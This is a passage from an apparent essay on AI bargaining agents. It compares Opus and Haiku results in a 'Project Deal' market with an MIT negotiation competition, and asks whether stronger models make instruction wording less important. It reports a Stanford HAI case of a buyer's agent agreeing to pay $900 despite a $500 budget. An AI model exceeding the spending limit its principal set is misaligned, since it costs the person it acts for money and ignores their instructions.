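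Finally, the Project Deal agents could choose among many partners. In the MIT competition, an agent that drove its counterpart away could only take its outside option. In a market, a buyer who meets a stubborn seller can look for something else to buy, and a seller with several bidders can get a high price without being tough, as happened with the ruby. This competition should reduce the effect of style.

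But it must have left the agents something to bargain over, because Opus still got better prices than Haiku in the same markets. Many sellers also had little competition for their goods. The real market had over 500 items for sale and only 186 deals. However, a market rewards skills that a fixed pair never uses, such as spotting a good listing or approaching the right person. Some of Opus's advantage may have come from these skills, which an instruction to haggle harder wouldn't improve.

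### Whether stronger models make wording less important

A stronger model can make some instructions unnecessary. The best models in Liang and Xu's experiments never accepted a loss-making contract, so a principal using one of them has less need to explain how to check the arithmetic. Advice on basic tactics may also help less when the model already bargains well.

Other instructions could become more important with a stronger model, because an instruction has no value if the agent ignores it. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. Choosing the budget more carefully would not have helped that buyer. If a model reliably keeps to its limits, the principal keeps or loses money depending on how well they choose the figure.

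To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to run the same varied set of instructions on weak and strong models and see whether the results differ less on the strong ones. The MIT entries would be a good set, but nobody appears to have published such a rerun. It should test the entries with and without the "clean slate" preface, because otherwise a change in how well models obey the preface could be mistaken for a change in how much the entrants' own wording matters.
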